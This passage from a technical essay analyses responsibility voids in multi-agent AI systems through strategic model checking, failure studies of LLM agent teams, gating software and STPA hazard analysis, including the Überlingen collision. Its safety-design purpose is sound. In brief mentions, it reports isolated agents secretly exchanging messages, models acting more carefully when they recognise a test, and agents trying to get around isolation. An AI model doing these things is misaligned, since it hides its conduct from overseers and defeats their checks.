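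In the data example, there are four states in which A and B have chosen their formats and H has yet to decide. Suppose the program merges all four. Halting in any of them leads to a run without data, so the merged model still shows that H can prevent corrupted data. But releasing leads to intact data from two of the states and corrupted data from the other two, so whether H can guarantee from the start that intact data is delivered is undefined. If the program instead keeps the states with matching formats separate from those with differing formats, the answer is false, because A and B can certainly choose different formats.

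Belardinelli and colleagues tested the method on a scheduler, where several processes compete for a computer's processor and an arbiter decides which one gets it. They checked whether two processes could ever hold the processor at once. With nine processes, merging all the states in which some process is waiting reduced the model from 2,817 states and 5.9 million transitions to 12 states and 123 may transitions. Building the merged model took about 18 minutes and checking it took about 30 seconds. Without merging, the checker took about an hour for three processes and exceeded its three-hour limit for four. The researchers also generated 10,000 random formulas and got a definite answer for 83% of them, though only on this scenario and with a grouping that an expert had chosen.

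The tool can't handle a formula in which one part must hold for some strategy of an agent and another part must hold for every strategy of the same agent. The formula for the whole void check has this form whenever two agents are eligible, because each is the coalition in one part and an outsider in the other. A designer can avoid the problem by running the tool once for each coalition, labelling the states where the answer is definitely true, and then searching the may transitions for a path to harm that passes through no labelled state.

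The theorem also assumes that agents always know the current state, but a learned agent can follow a strategy that treats two groups of states differently only if it can tell the groups apart. The tool builds the full model before it merges anything, and the model for ten processes didn't fit into memory. For agents built on language models, nobody has a full model to start from, so the designer has to write the two lists of actions directly.

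### Runs that hang

A game with simultaneous moves assumes a common clock, but software agents work at their own pace and often wait for one another. If two agents each wait for the other, the run hangs. Many checkers consider only runs that continue forever, and because they ignore runs that hang, they can report that a coalition has an ability it lacks.

In an example from Jamroga and colleagues, a steering chair either cancels a conference because of an epidemic or lets it open. Once it is open, the general chair and the organising chair must agree to hold it on site or online. These two can't stop the conference from opening. But if the general chair insists on an on-site conference and the organising chair on an online one, every run in which the conference opens hangs, and the checker discards those runs. This leaves only the run in which the steering chair cancels, so the checker wrongly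 reports that the other two can keep the conference from opening. In a void check, the same error would label a state as safe when nobody in the coalition could prevent the harm.

Jamroga and colleagues fix this by adding a silent step, in which nothing changes, wherever the agents' choices can block the system. The hanging run then continues forever with the conference open, and the checker includes it. *Synthesis in Distributed Environments* (2017) addresses a related problem, that a strategy could avoid every bad outcome by refusing to move. It requires a strategy to allow some move whenever the system would otherwise stop. For the approver H, the model has to show what the real system does if H never answers. H's silence prevents corrupted releases if the system waits, but causes them if the system releases the file after an hour.

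With silent steps, outsiders can block most plans that need their cooperation. A coalition can then usually guarantee that it will prevent an event, such as a corrupted release, but not that it will bring one about, such as a delivery. Jamroga and colleagues therefore offer an optional assumption that outsiders always proceed if they can. This assumption limits what outsiders can do in the model, so it is sound only if something in the real system, such as a time limit with a default action, forces them to proceed.

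Another way to model unpredictable timing is to add an agent that controls it. In *HyperATL* (2022), a scheduler decides, after the other agents have fixed their moves, whether the system advances or stays put. If the scheduler belongs to no eligible coalition, the check covers every possible delay of the whole system. Such a delay can hold up a delivery forever, but it can't cause a corrupted release, because nothing happens while the system is stopped. The designer needs a separate delay for each agent to represent the dangerous case, in which H's command is late and A's is not.

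### Open-ended actions and unplanned channels

*AgenTracer* (2025) describes a language-model system in a form close to the game that the check needs, with a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule for whose turn it is, and the probabilities of the next state. But it aims to find the agent and the step that made a recorded run fail, so it can start from the record. Before deployment there is no such record, so the designer has to specify the states and actions.

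A language-model agent's actions are hard to list because it acts by writing text, which its tools turn into commands. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ possible commands of 100 printable characters. A designer can list effects instead, such as reading a file, changing a file, sending a message or releasing data. For outsiders, the list is safe if it covers everything that the agent's accounts and network connections allow, including things the agent has never done. An agent that can write and run its own programs may be able to produce almost every effect on the list, so the check will probably report voids unless something external restricts the agent.

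Agents may also communicate in ways that nobody planned, so a model that assumes they are isolated can be wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

Communication among outsiders doesn't by itself change the result of the ordinary check, because the check already lets them choose the worst combination of actions. But isolation may lead a designer to give each agent its own model, and the check then misses every path to harm that needs two agents. Isolation can also make risks look independent when they are not. Suppose two approvers must both agree to a release, and each misses 1% of corrupted files. If their mistakes are independent, one corrupted file in 10,000 gets through. If they share information and make the same mistakes, one in 100 does.

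According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), existing methods for diagnosing failures rely mainly on records of runs and don't use the communication structure between agents as an input. Cranefield and Oren distinguish closed systems, which one designer plans, from open ones, in which agents must interpret norms and expectations for themselves. The designer of a closed system can list every agent and channel, but in an open system the lists may be out of date by the time the check has run.

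### What such an agent can do and know

In the game, H is able to stop corrupted data if some rule for choosing H's actions would stop it, even if H could not carry out that rule. For example, "Halt if any of these ten million records is wrong" is a valid strategy even if H has ten seconds to decide. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) addresses this by defining a form of ability limited by what agents can compute. For a language model, it helps to separate three senses of "able".

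| Sense | What it means for H | How a designer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| **Option** | H has a halt command, and it works | inspect and test the software around H |
| **Competence** | H halts on differing formats when told exactly what to look for | run trials with clear instructions |
| **Practice** | H halts on differing formats in ordinary work | examine records of ordinary runs |

The ordinary check requires only that an agent have the option to keep corrupted data from customers, and the stricter check also requires that the agent be competent to do so. A system can pass either check even if the agent never does this in practice, and corrupted data would then still reach customers.

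An upper bound on what a language model can know is easier to establish than a lower bound. The model's next output depends on its parameters, its current input, and chance. If two states give H the same input, H can't act differently in them except by chance, so the designer should link them, as in the earlier definition of uniform strategies. H can use something it read an hour ago only if it is still in the input or in notes that H can open.

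However, H may receive different inputs in two states and still fail to tell them apart. For example, H may overlook the line that reveals a mismatch if it is the 40,000th in a log. To keep the model sound, the designer should treat H as knowing a fact only if H reliably acts on it in trials, or if the software puts it where H is very unlikely to miss it.

Since H's output is partly random, H may halt one mismatched file and release the next. Suppose H misses 2% of mismatched files and receives 50 of them a day. H then releases an average of one corrupted file a day, even though the check correctly reports that H could have stopped each of them. Trials may also underestimate the miss rate, because real files are messier than test files or because the model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test.

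If the supplier replaces the language model behind H, the game doesn't change as long as H has the same two commands, but the trials no longer count as evidence because they measured a different model. The designer has to repeat the trials after every update, including updates to other agents that H relies on.

### Measurements of failure

Several studies have examined how systems of language-model agents fail in practice. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks with the help of six expert annotators. Their data set has more than 1,600 traces, which are records of complete runs, and the systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks. They sort the failures into 14 types in three groups:

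- poor system design, such as ambiguous specifications or unclear roles;
- misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input;
- poor verification, such as missing or incorrect checks of the result.

The frequencies of the 14 types call for some caution because a language model assigned the labels, as Cemri and colleagues explain in notes on the published data. People labelled a smaller set in several rounds, but each round used a different version of the list, with 18, 17, 17 and then 14 types, so codes from different rounds aren't comparable.

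*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an architectural specification alone doesn't show which of the 14 failure types a system is most likely to have. The void check can therefore establish from the design who could stop a bad result, but not how often bad results will occur.

Incorrect verification is the most relevant type for approvers like H. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same list of types to investigation agents that use three newer models. Incorrect verification shows the largest gap of any type between failed and successful runs.

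| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 66% | 14% |
| **Kimi-K2** | 83% | 43% |
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | 94% | 50% |

These systems had a verification step that often didn't work. The figures don't prove that bad verification caused the failures, since both may be more common on hard tasks. But they are a reason to doubt a design that passes only because a language model approves each result. They also show how much can change when a supplier replaces one model with another.

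Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and programming. The agents ended with a wrong answer in 3,543 of them, and a language model labelled the errors in the 3,211 of these runs that lasted more than one round. Three people each annotated a sample of 200 runs, and the model's labels matched the final human labels well, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed error types.

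The agents failed to recover from an error or to use a correction in 94.9% of the failed debates. In 83.4%, they reached agreement badly, for example by settling on an answer too early. At least one error also appeared in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Mistakes in reasoning appeared in 35% of each group, but failures to recover appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones.

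Pitre and colleagues also found that groups often suppressed correct answers held by a minority. If the whole group is an eligible coalition, a design with this problem still passes the void check, because the members could all have adopted the right answer. Passing the check may therefore be weak evidence that the group will reach the right answer in practice.

Agents also failed to use information in their input. After agreeing too early, they were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool result later as in comparable rounds. A model that treats everything in an agent's input as known would miss this.

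The study also compared designs on the same questions, changing one feature at a time, so it roughly tests the repairs discussed earlier. Letting agents retrieve documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce the failure rate, nor did adding a hierarchy or explicit roles. Larger teams made reasoning errors less often but suppressed correct minority answers more often. Teams whose members all used the same model recovered from errors less often than mixed teams, perhaps because their members had the same blind spots. This is a reason not to assume that two approvers make independent mistakes.

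These results support giving agents more information before adding more agents. However, they come from open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and the rates may differ for stronger models. Debates about questions also differ from work in which agents change files or send data.

Studies of how multi-agent systems fail can help a designer build the model. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) starts from the idea that the failures of one fixed system are often limited in number and recur. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents a method that derives a list of failure types from a system's own traces and accepts the list only if independent annotators apply it consistently to held-out traces. The designer can add each type to the list of things that agents might do. That list will still leave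 out failures that haven't happened yet, so a check based on it can find voids but can't show that there are none.

### Verifying a small network

If H is a small neural network instead of a language model, a program can sometimes prove what H will do. Many such networks consist of units that either output zero or are active, meaning they pass their input on unchanged. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, and a program can check whether any input in a given range leads to a wrong output. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns of active units, so the program has to rule out most of them in large groups. A standard test case is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about this size.

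The guarantee is stronger than the void check requires, because it shows that H will halt for every input in the range, not only that H could. But it depends on the range and on whatever turns the real situation into the network's inputs. If a faulty sensor reports two differing formats as matching, the network will release the corrupted data, even though its output is correct for the input it received.

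The method doesn't extend to the agents that most designers now want to use. The smallest model in the debate study has 3 billion parameters, and it reads text. Even if a program could analyse a network of that size, the designer would need an exact description of every text from which H should conclude that the data is corrupted. If the harm is as simple as a mismatch between two formats, an ordinary program can compare them without a neural network.

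### Estimating the game from simulation

A designer can instead run the system many times in a simulation and estimate how often each action leads to each result. Suppose H halts in all 299 simulated runs with differing formats. With 95% confidence, H's failure rate under those conditions is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The designer can put such estimates into a game with chance and check for quantitative voids.

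The estimate depends heavily on which states the simulation reaches. If A and B choose different formats in only 5% of runs, 299 runs contain about 15 mismatches. If H halts in all 15, the designer can conclude only that its failure rate on mismatched files is below about 18%. The designer should therefore create the rare states on purpose.

Simulation also tends to err in the unsafe direction. The other agents do only what they happened to do in the simulated runs, whereas the check must cover the worst they could do. H may also fail in a situation that never came up. Simulation is good at finding problems, because a run that ends in harm shows that the path exists, at least in the simulator. If no run ends in harm, the statistical guarantee covers only the tested conditions, so it doesn't hold for agents that behave differently later.

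### Building the model into the software

The most direct way to make a model sound is to restrict the system until it fits the model. In the data example, the designer can put a small program, called the gate, between the agents and the customers. A and B can write only to a closed folder, and only the gate can send files out. After both agents have finished, the gate locks the files, shows H the two formats and accepts only "release" or "halt". If H gives any other answer, or none within ten minutes, the gate halts the run.

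If the gate works, A can't publish directly, H's command can't arrive too late, and a hanging run ends in a halt. The gate also ensures that H acts after A and B, however fast each of them works. A language model may write anything, but its outputs can have only two different effects. The designer can then build a game with a few states, and if that game passes the check, the result applies to the real system for every harm that goes through the gate.

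Rules written into an agent's instructions give much less assurance than a gate. In the terms used earlier for norms, a gate is regimenting, while an instruction not to publish files directly is at best sanctioning. A sound model therefore includes A's option to publish directly until somebody removes the permission.

The guarantee covers H's options but not H's competence or what H actually does, so H may still approve a corrupted file. If a program can detect the harm, the gate should check for it and halt the run if it finds it, which makes the harm impossible and removes any void. H is then needed only for judgements that no program can make reliably, such as whether a report would mislead its readers. These are also the cases where it is hardest to test whether H knows what to do.

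The guarantee also depends on the gate being the only way out. The gate is ordinary software, small enough to test thoroughly and perhaps to verify, but the folder, accounts and network around it are larger. A designer who relies on isolation has to test it against agents that try to get around it, and keep monitoring it once the system is in use.

People often choose language-model agents because they can use many tools without a fixed plan, so these restrictions make agents less useful. A designer can let agents work freely inside the closed folder and restrict only the actions that could cause a harm on the list. This works for releasing data, where the harm can happen through only one exit. It works less well for an agent that has to send emails, spend money and change live records, because almost every action can cause harm and would have to wait at a gate.

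## Hazard analysis in engineering as a comparable check

To run the void check, a designer needs a list of harms, a list of each agent's actions and a record of what each agent can see. The check can't find a harm or an action that is missing from these lists. Safety engineers face the same problem with aircraft and power plants, and they have systematic methods for drawing up such lists. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the closest to the void check because it treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it with colleagues, and the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it.

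Older methods of hazard analysis start from component failures. In fault tree analysis, engineers work backwards from an accident to the component failures that could combine to cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis, they take each component in turn and work out what happens if it fails. Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers using these methods miss accidents in which every component works as intended. For example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the motion disabled them even though no part had failed, and they blocked the decks until tow trucks came. Many responsibility voids arise in the same way. When agents A and B corrupt the data by choosing different formats, neither format is wrong in itself.

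### The four steps

STPA analysts first list the *losses* that people with a stake in the system want to avoid, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A nuclear plant's engineers can't control the wind, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Reversing each hazard gives a *safety constraint*, in this case that the plant must not release radioactive material.

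The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who controls what. A *controller* is a person, program or organisation that issues commands, called control actions, to achieve a goal. *Feedback* is the information that comes back from the process it controls. A controller's *process model* is its set of beliefs about that process, which it uses to decide what to do. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because of a wrong process model. When its legs unfolded, their sensors sent false signals, as engineers expected such sensors to do. The software registered these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

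The third step is to find *unsafe control actions*, commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The table applies the four types to the earlier example in which an approver, H, sees two data formats and then releases the data or halts the run.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example with H's command to halt |
|---|---|
| **Not given when needed** | the formats differ and H doesn't halt |
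| **Given when it causes a hazard** | the formats match and H halts, so customers get no data |
| **Given too early, too late or in the wrong order** | H halts after the file has gone out |
| **Stopped too soon or continued too long** | H puts the run on hold, then lifts the hold before anyone has fixed the mismatch |

In the last step, analysts write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a correct one might have no effect. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an automatic brake that doesn't engage on a wet runway. The wheels slide instead of turning, so the brake's controller receives a wheel speed that is too low, and its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne. In another scenario, the controller sends the right command but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the brakes.

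### How the two methods correspond

Most of the terms in STPA have a counterpart in the void check.

| STPA | Void check |
|---|---|
| **Hazard** | harm |
| **Controller** | agent |
| **Control action** | action, from which a strategy and preventive ability are built |
| **Process model and feedback** | what the agent knows, and which states it can tell apart |
| **Hazard that no controller can prevent** | responsibility void |
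| **Several controllers who can each prevent the hazard** | diffusion of responsibility |

Leveson and Thomas point out that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw. A controller may lack the feedback it needs to choose safely, as when H can't see the formats. Feedback may also go to someone who can do nothing about it, like the monitor who saw the formats but could neither act nor send messages.

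In the last row of the table, several controllers can produce either diffusion or a void, depending on how their commands combine. Suppose a supervisor and an operator control the release of a file.

| Control structure | Who can guarantee that a corrupted file stays in |
|---|---|
| **Either can halt, and a halt is final** | both |
| **The supervisor instructs the operator, who alone can release or halt** | the operator |
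| **The supervisor can also halt directly** | both |
| **The supervisor can also release directly, even after the operator halts** | neither |

Leveson and Thomas recommend letting several operators abort an operation when speed matters, but warn of diffusion of responsibility, since each may assume that another will act. A chain of command makes duties clearer but slows the response. As the second row shows, the supervisor in a chain has no preventive ability because the operator may ignore the instruction. Leveson and Thomas likewise tell analysts not to assume that anyone obeys a command.

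The two checks differ when a capable controller exists. In the void check, the program assumes that the agent under test carries out its best strategy perfectly while everyone else does the worst they can. If H can halt every corrupted run, the design passes. STPA analysts assume that H may fail too, so they start from H's ability to halt and list the unsafe control actions H could take. They do this even if the design has a backup, because the backup may also fail.

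The methods also differ in what they can prove. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", but this means only that every unsafe control action belongs to one of the types, not that analysts have found every hazard, context or scenario. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. The void check covers every path and combination of choices, but only within its model. A control structure is not an executable model, so a program can't search it for such paths.

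### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation, or BFU, reconstructed the events in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). A single air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft, which were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Each carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft independently of the ground. If two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

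| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| **21:33:24** | An alarm alerts controllers in Karlsruhe, who then call Zurich 11 times without getting through |
| **21:34:42** | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| **21:34:49** | The Zurich controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| **21:34:56** | TCAS issues advisories for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| **21:35:03** | The Zurich controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
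| **21:35:19** | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear the message |
| **21:35:32** | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Boeing crew followed its TCAS advisory. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

All four types of unsafe control action occurred:

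- *Not given:* the controller left both aircraft at the same height as they converged.
- *Given when unsafe:* he repeated the instruction to descend after the Tupolev's crew had received an advisory to climb.
- *Too late:* his first instruction came 43 seconds before the collision, too late to ensure the required separation.
- *Stopped too soon:* the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the control column six seconds after the advisory, which stopped the descent from steepening, but pushed it forward again three seconds later.

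The loss scenarios explain why the controller's process model was wrong. His colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, so he was working at two stations and handling a delayed Airbus. Maintenance had disabled the visual collision alert, and he didn't know. Nobody in the control room noticed the audible alert. TCAS didn't transmit its advisories to the ground, so he didn't know that the Boeing was descending too. He thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

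The void check reveals a different part of the problem. Suppose each crew chooses once whether to climb, stay level or descend, and the aircraft collide if both crews make the same choice.

| | Tupolev climbs | Tupolev stays level | Tupolev descends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Boeing climbs** | collision | safe | safe |
| **Boeing stays level** | safe | collision | safe |
| **Boeing descends** | safe | safe | collision |

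Every row and column contains a collision, so neither crew could have guaranteed safety alone. All three collisions are voids for single agents. Adding the controller to the model doesn't remove the voids, since either crew can ignore him. In a model where both crews always obeyed him, he could prevent a collision, but the real system would still have the void.

Either plan would have worked that night. The TCAS plan had the Boeing descend and the Tupolev climb, while the controller's plan had the Boeing stay level and the Tupolev descend. If the Boeing had stayed level and the Tupolev had flown the path it actually flew, about 1,100 feet would have separated them. They collided because the two crews followed different plans. An STPA analyst could find this failure by asking what happens when the controller and TCAS issue conflicting commands, whereas the program finds it by checking all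 nine combinations.

If the two crews count as an eligible pair, the design passes, because they could have prevented the collision together. In practice, this depended on both following TCAS. According to the BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's philosophy is that the only permitted response to an advisory is to follow it. The Tupolev's crew didn't take into account that the Boeing had very likely received the opposite advisory. The rules prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

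The BFU recommended that pilots follow an advisory at once and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. In the simplified game, the second rule alone still lets both aircraft stay level and collide. Each crew would then be responsible, since following its own advisory would have been safe as long as the other crew obeyed the rule. With both rules in force, a collision can happen only if a crew breaks one. As with the laws discussed earlier, the two rules ensure that somebody is responsible for every collision, but they don't give either crew the power to prevent a collision whatever the other crew does.

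The result also depends on when the game begins. If it begins before take-off, either crew can prevent the collision by staying on the ground, so the design passes for the same reason as a design with an off switch.

Neither method replaces the other here. The table of nine combinations would be the same if Zurich had had a full staff and working telephones. STPA analysts would examine the staffing and the telephones, and several of the BFU's recommendations correspond to STPA scenarios, including at least two controllers on duty, automatic rerouting of calls, an alarm that sounds until somebody acknowledges it, and transmission of TCAS advisories to the ground. But these scenarios are easier to write after an investigation than before an accident. The air navigation company had not assessed the risks of either its night staffing or the maintenance work.

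### Coordination between controllers

The Überlingen crews depended on each other's choices. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, argued that existing methods offered limited guidance on coordination between interdependent decision-makers, and extended STPA to cover it. Analysts using the extension, STPA-Coordination, look for loss scenarios in the coordination itself, as well as in each controller's own commands and feedback. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, apply it to teams of people and autonomous systems.

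This brings STPA closer to the void check, but the two still answer different questions. An analyst studying coordination between the crews would ask how each learns what the other will do and which instruction takes priority. The void check shows whether either crew could prevent an accident alone. If one could, poor coordination may still lead to an accident, but that crew had the power to prevent it. If neither could, safety depends entirely on their coordination.

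### Evidence and uses in AI

Leveson and Thomas report that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, failure modes and effects analysis, and other older methods. In all of them, they write, STPA analysts found every cause the older methods had revealed and many more, often involving software or components that had not failed. In some comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA revealed its cause. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

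These claims are strong, but the handbook gives no counts of the causes found or the hours spent. Leveson, who co-wrote it, also developed the method and so has an interest in it. A blind test against a real accident is good evidence that analysts can find a cause in advance, but a longer list of causes makes a system safer only if the extra causes are real and the designers act on them.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that STPA can identify causal factors that less structured analysis may miss. He suggests using it alongside existing safeguards such as model evaluations and emergency procedures.

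*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. One hazard it identifies is that safeguards don't match what the deployed model can do. The corresponding constraint requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. A void check with a fixed list of actions would miss this hazard, because a new version of the model may be able to do things the old one couldn't. The designer would have to update the list and run the check again.

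Analysts can also use language models to help write the hazard analysis, which creates hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of such a tool, whose controllers include the language model, a software layer that validates results, an export gate and an on-call engineer. The STPA showed that the tool might fail to log a call to the model, attribute two results to different versions of the model, or email a report before anyone had resolved its validation errors. Somebody could also tamper with the system description to steer the tool's analysis. Each hazard led to a safety constraint. A designer who uses a language model to draw up the lists for the void check runs similar risks, because if the model leaves out an action, the design may pass when it should fail.

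### Using both methods together

The two methods fit together well because analysts using STPA produce most of what the void check needs. No published study appears to have tried the combination, but a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Define the losses and hazards, and use the hazards as the list of harms.
2. Draw the control structure. The controllers become agents, their control actions become actions, and the feedback determines which states each agent can tell apart.
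3. Write the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. Add any new action or delay that they reveal to the list of what agents outside the coalition might do, and remove any ability that a coalition might not really have.
4. Run the void check on every combination of choices. Treat each void as a new loss scenario, repair the design and return to the second step.

In the data example, the first model passes because H can halt every corrupted run. An analyst who then considers how H might halt too late has to find out what can happen to a file while H is deciding. She may discover that A can publish the file directly, which creates the void described earlier. The designer can then remove A's permission to publish and run the check again.

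Splitting the work this way also saves effort. With 20 agents who each have two actions, an analyst considers 40 actions under four types, which makes 160 entries, although some will need several contexts. If the agents act at the same time, they have over a million combinations of choices. People can judge whether each entry is realistic, while a program searches the combinations.

The void check can also show analysts where to look hardest. If a design passes only because H can halt the run, analysts should write the most detailed loss scenarios for H's halt command, including H missing a mismatch, H being away, and the command not reaching the software. If two agents can each prevent the harm, analysts should consider whether each might leave prevention to the other, and whether one fault could disable both.
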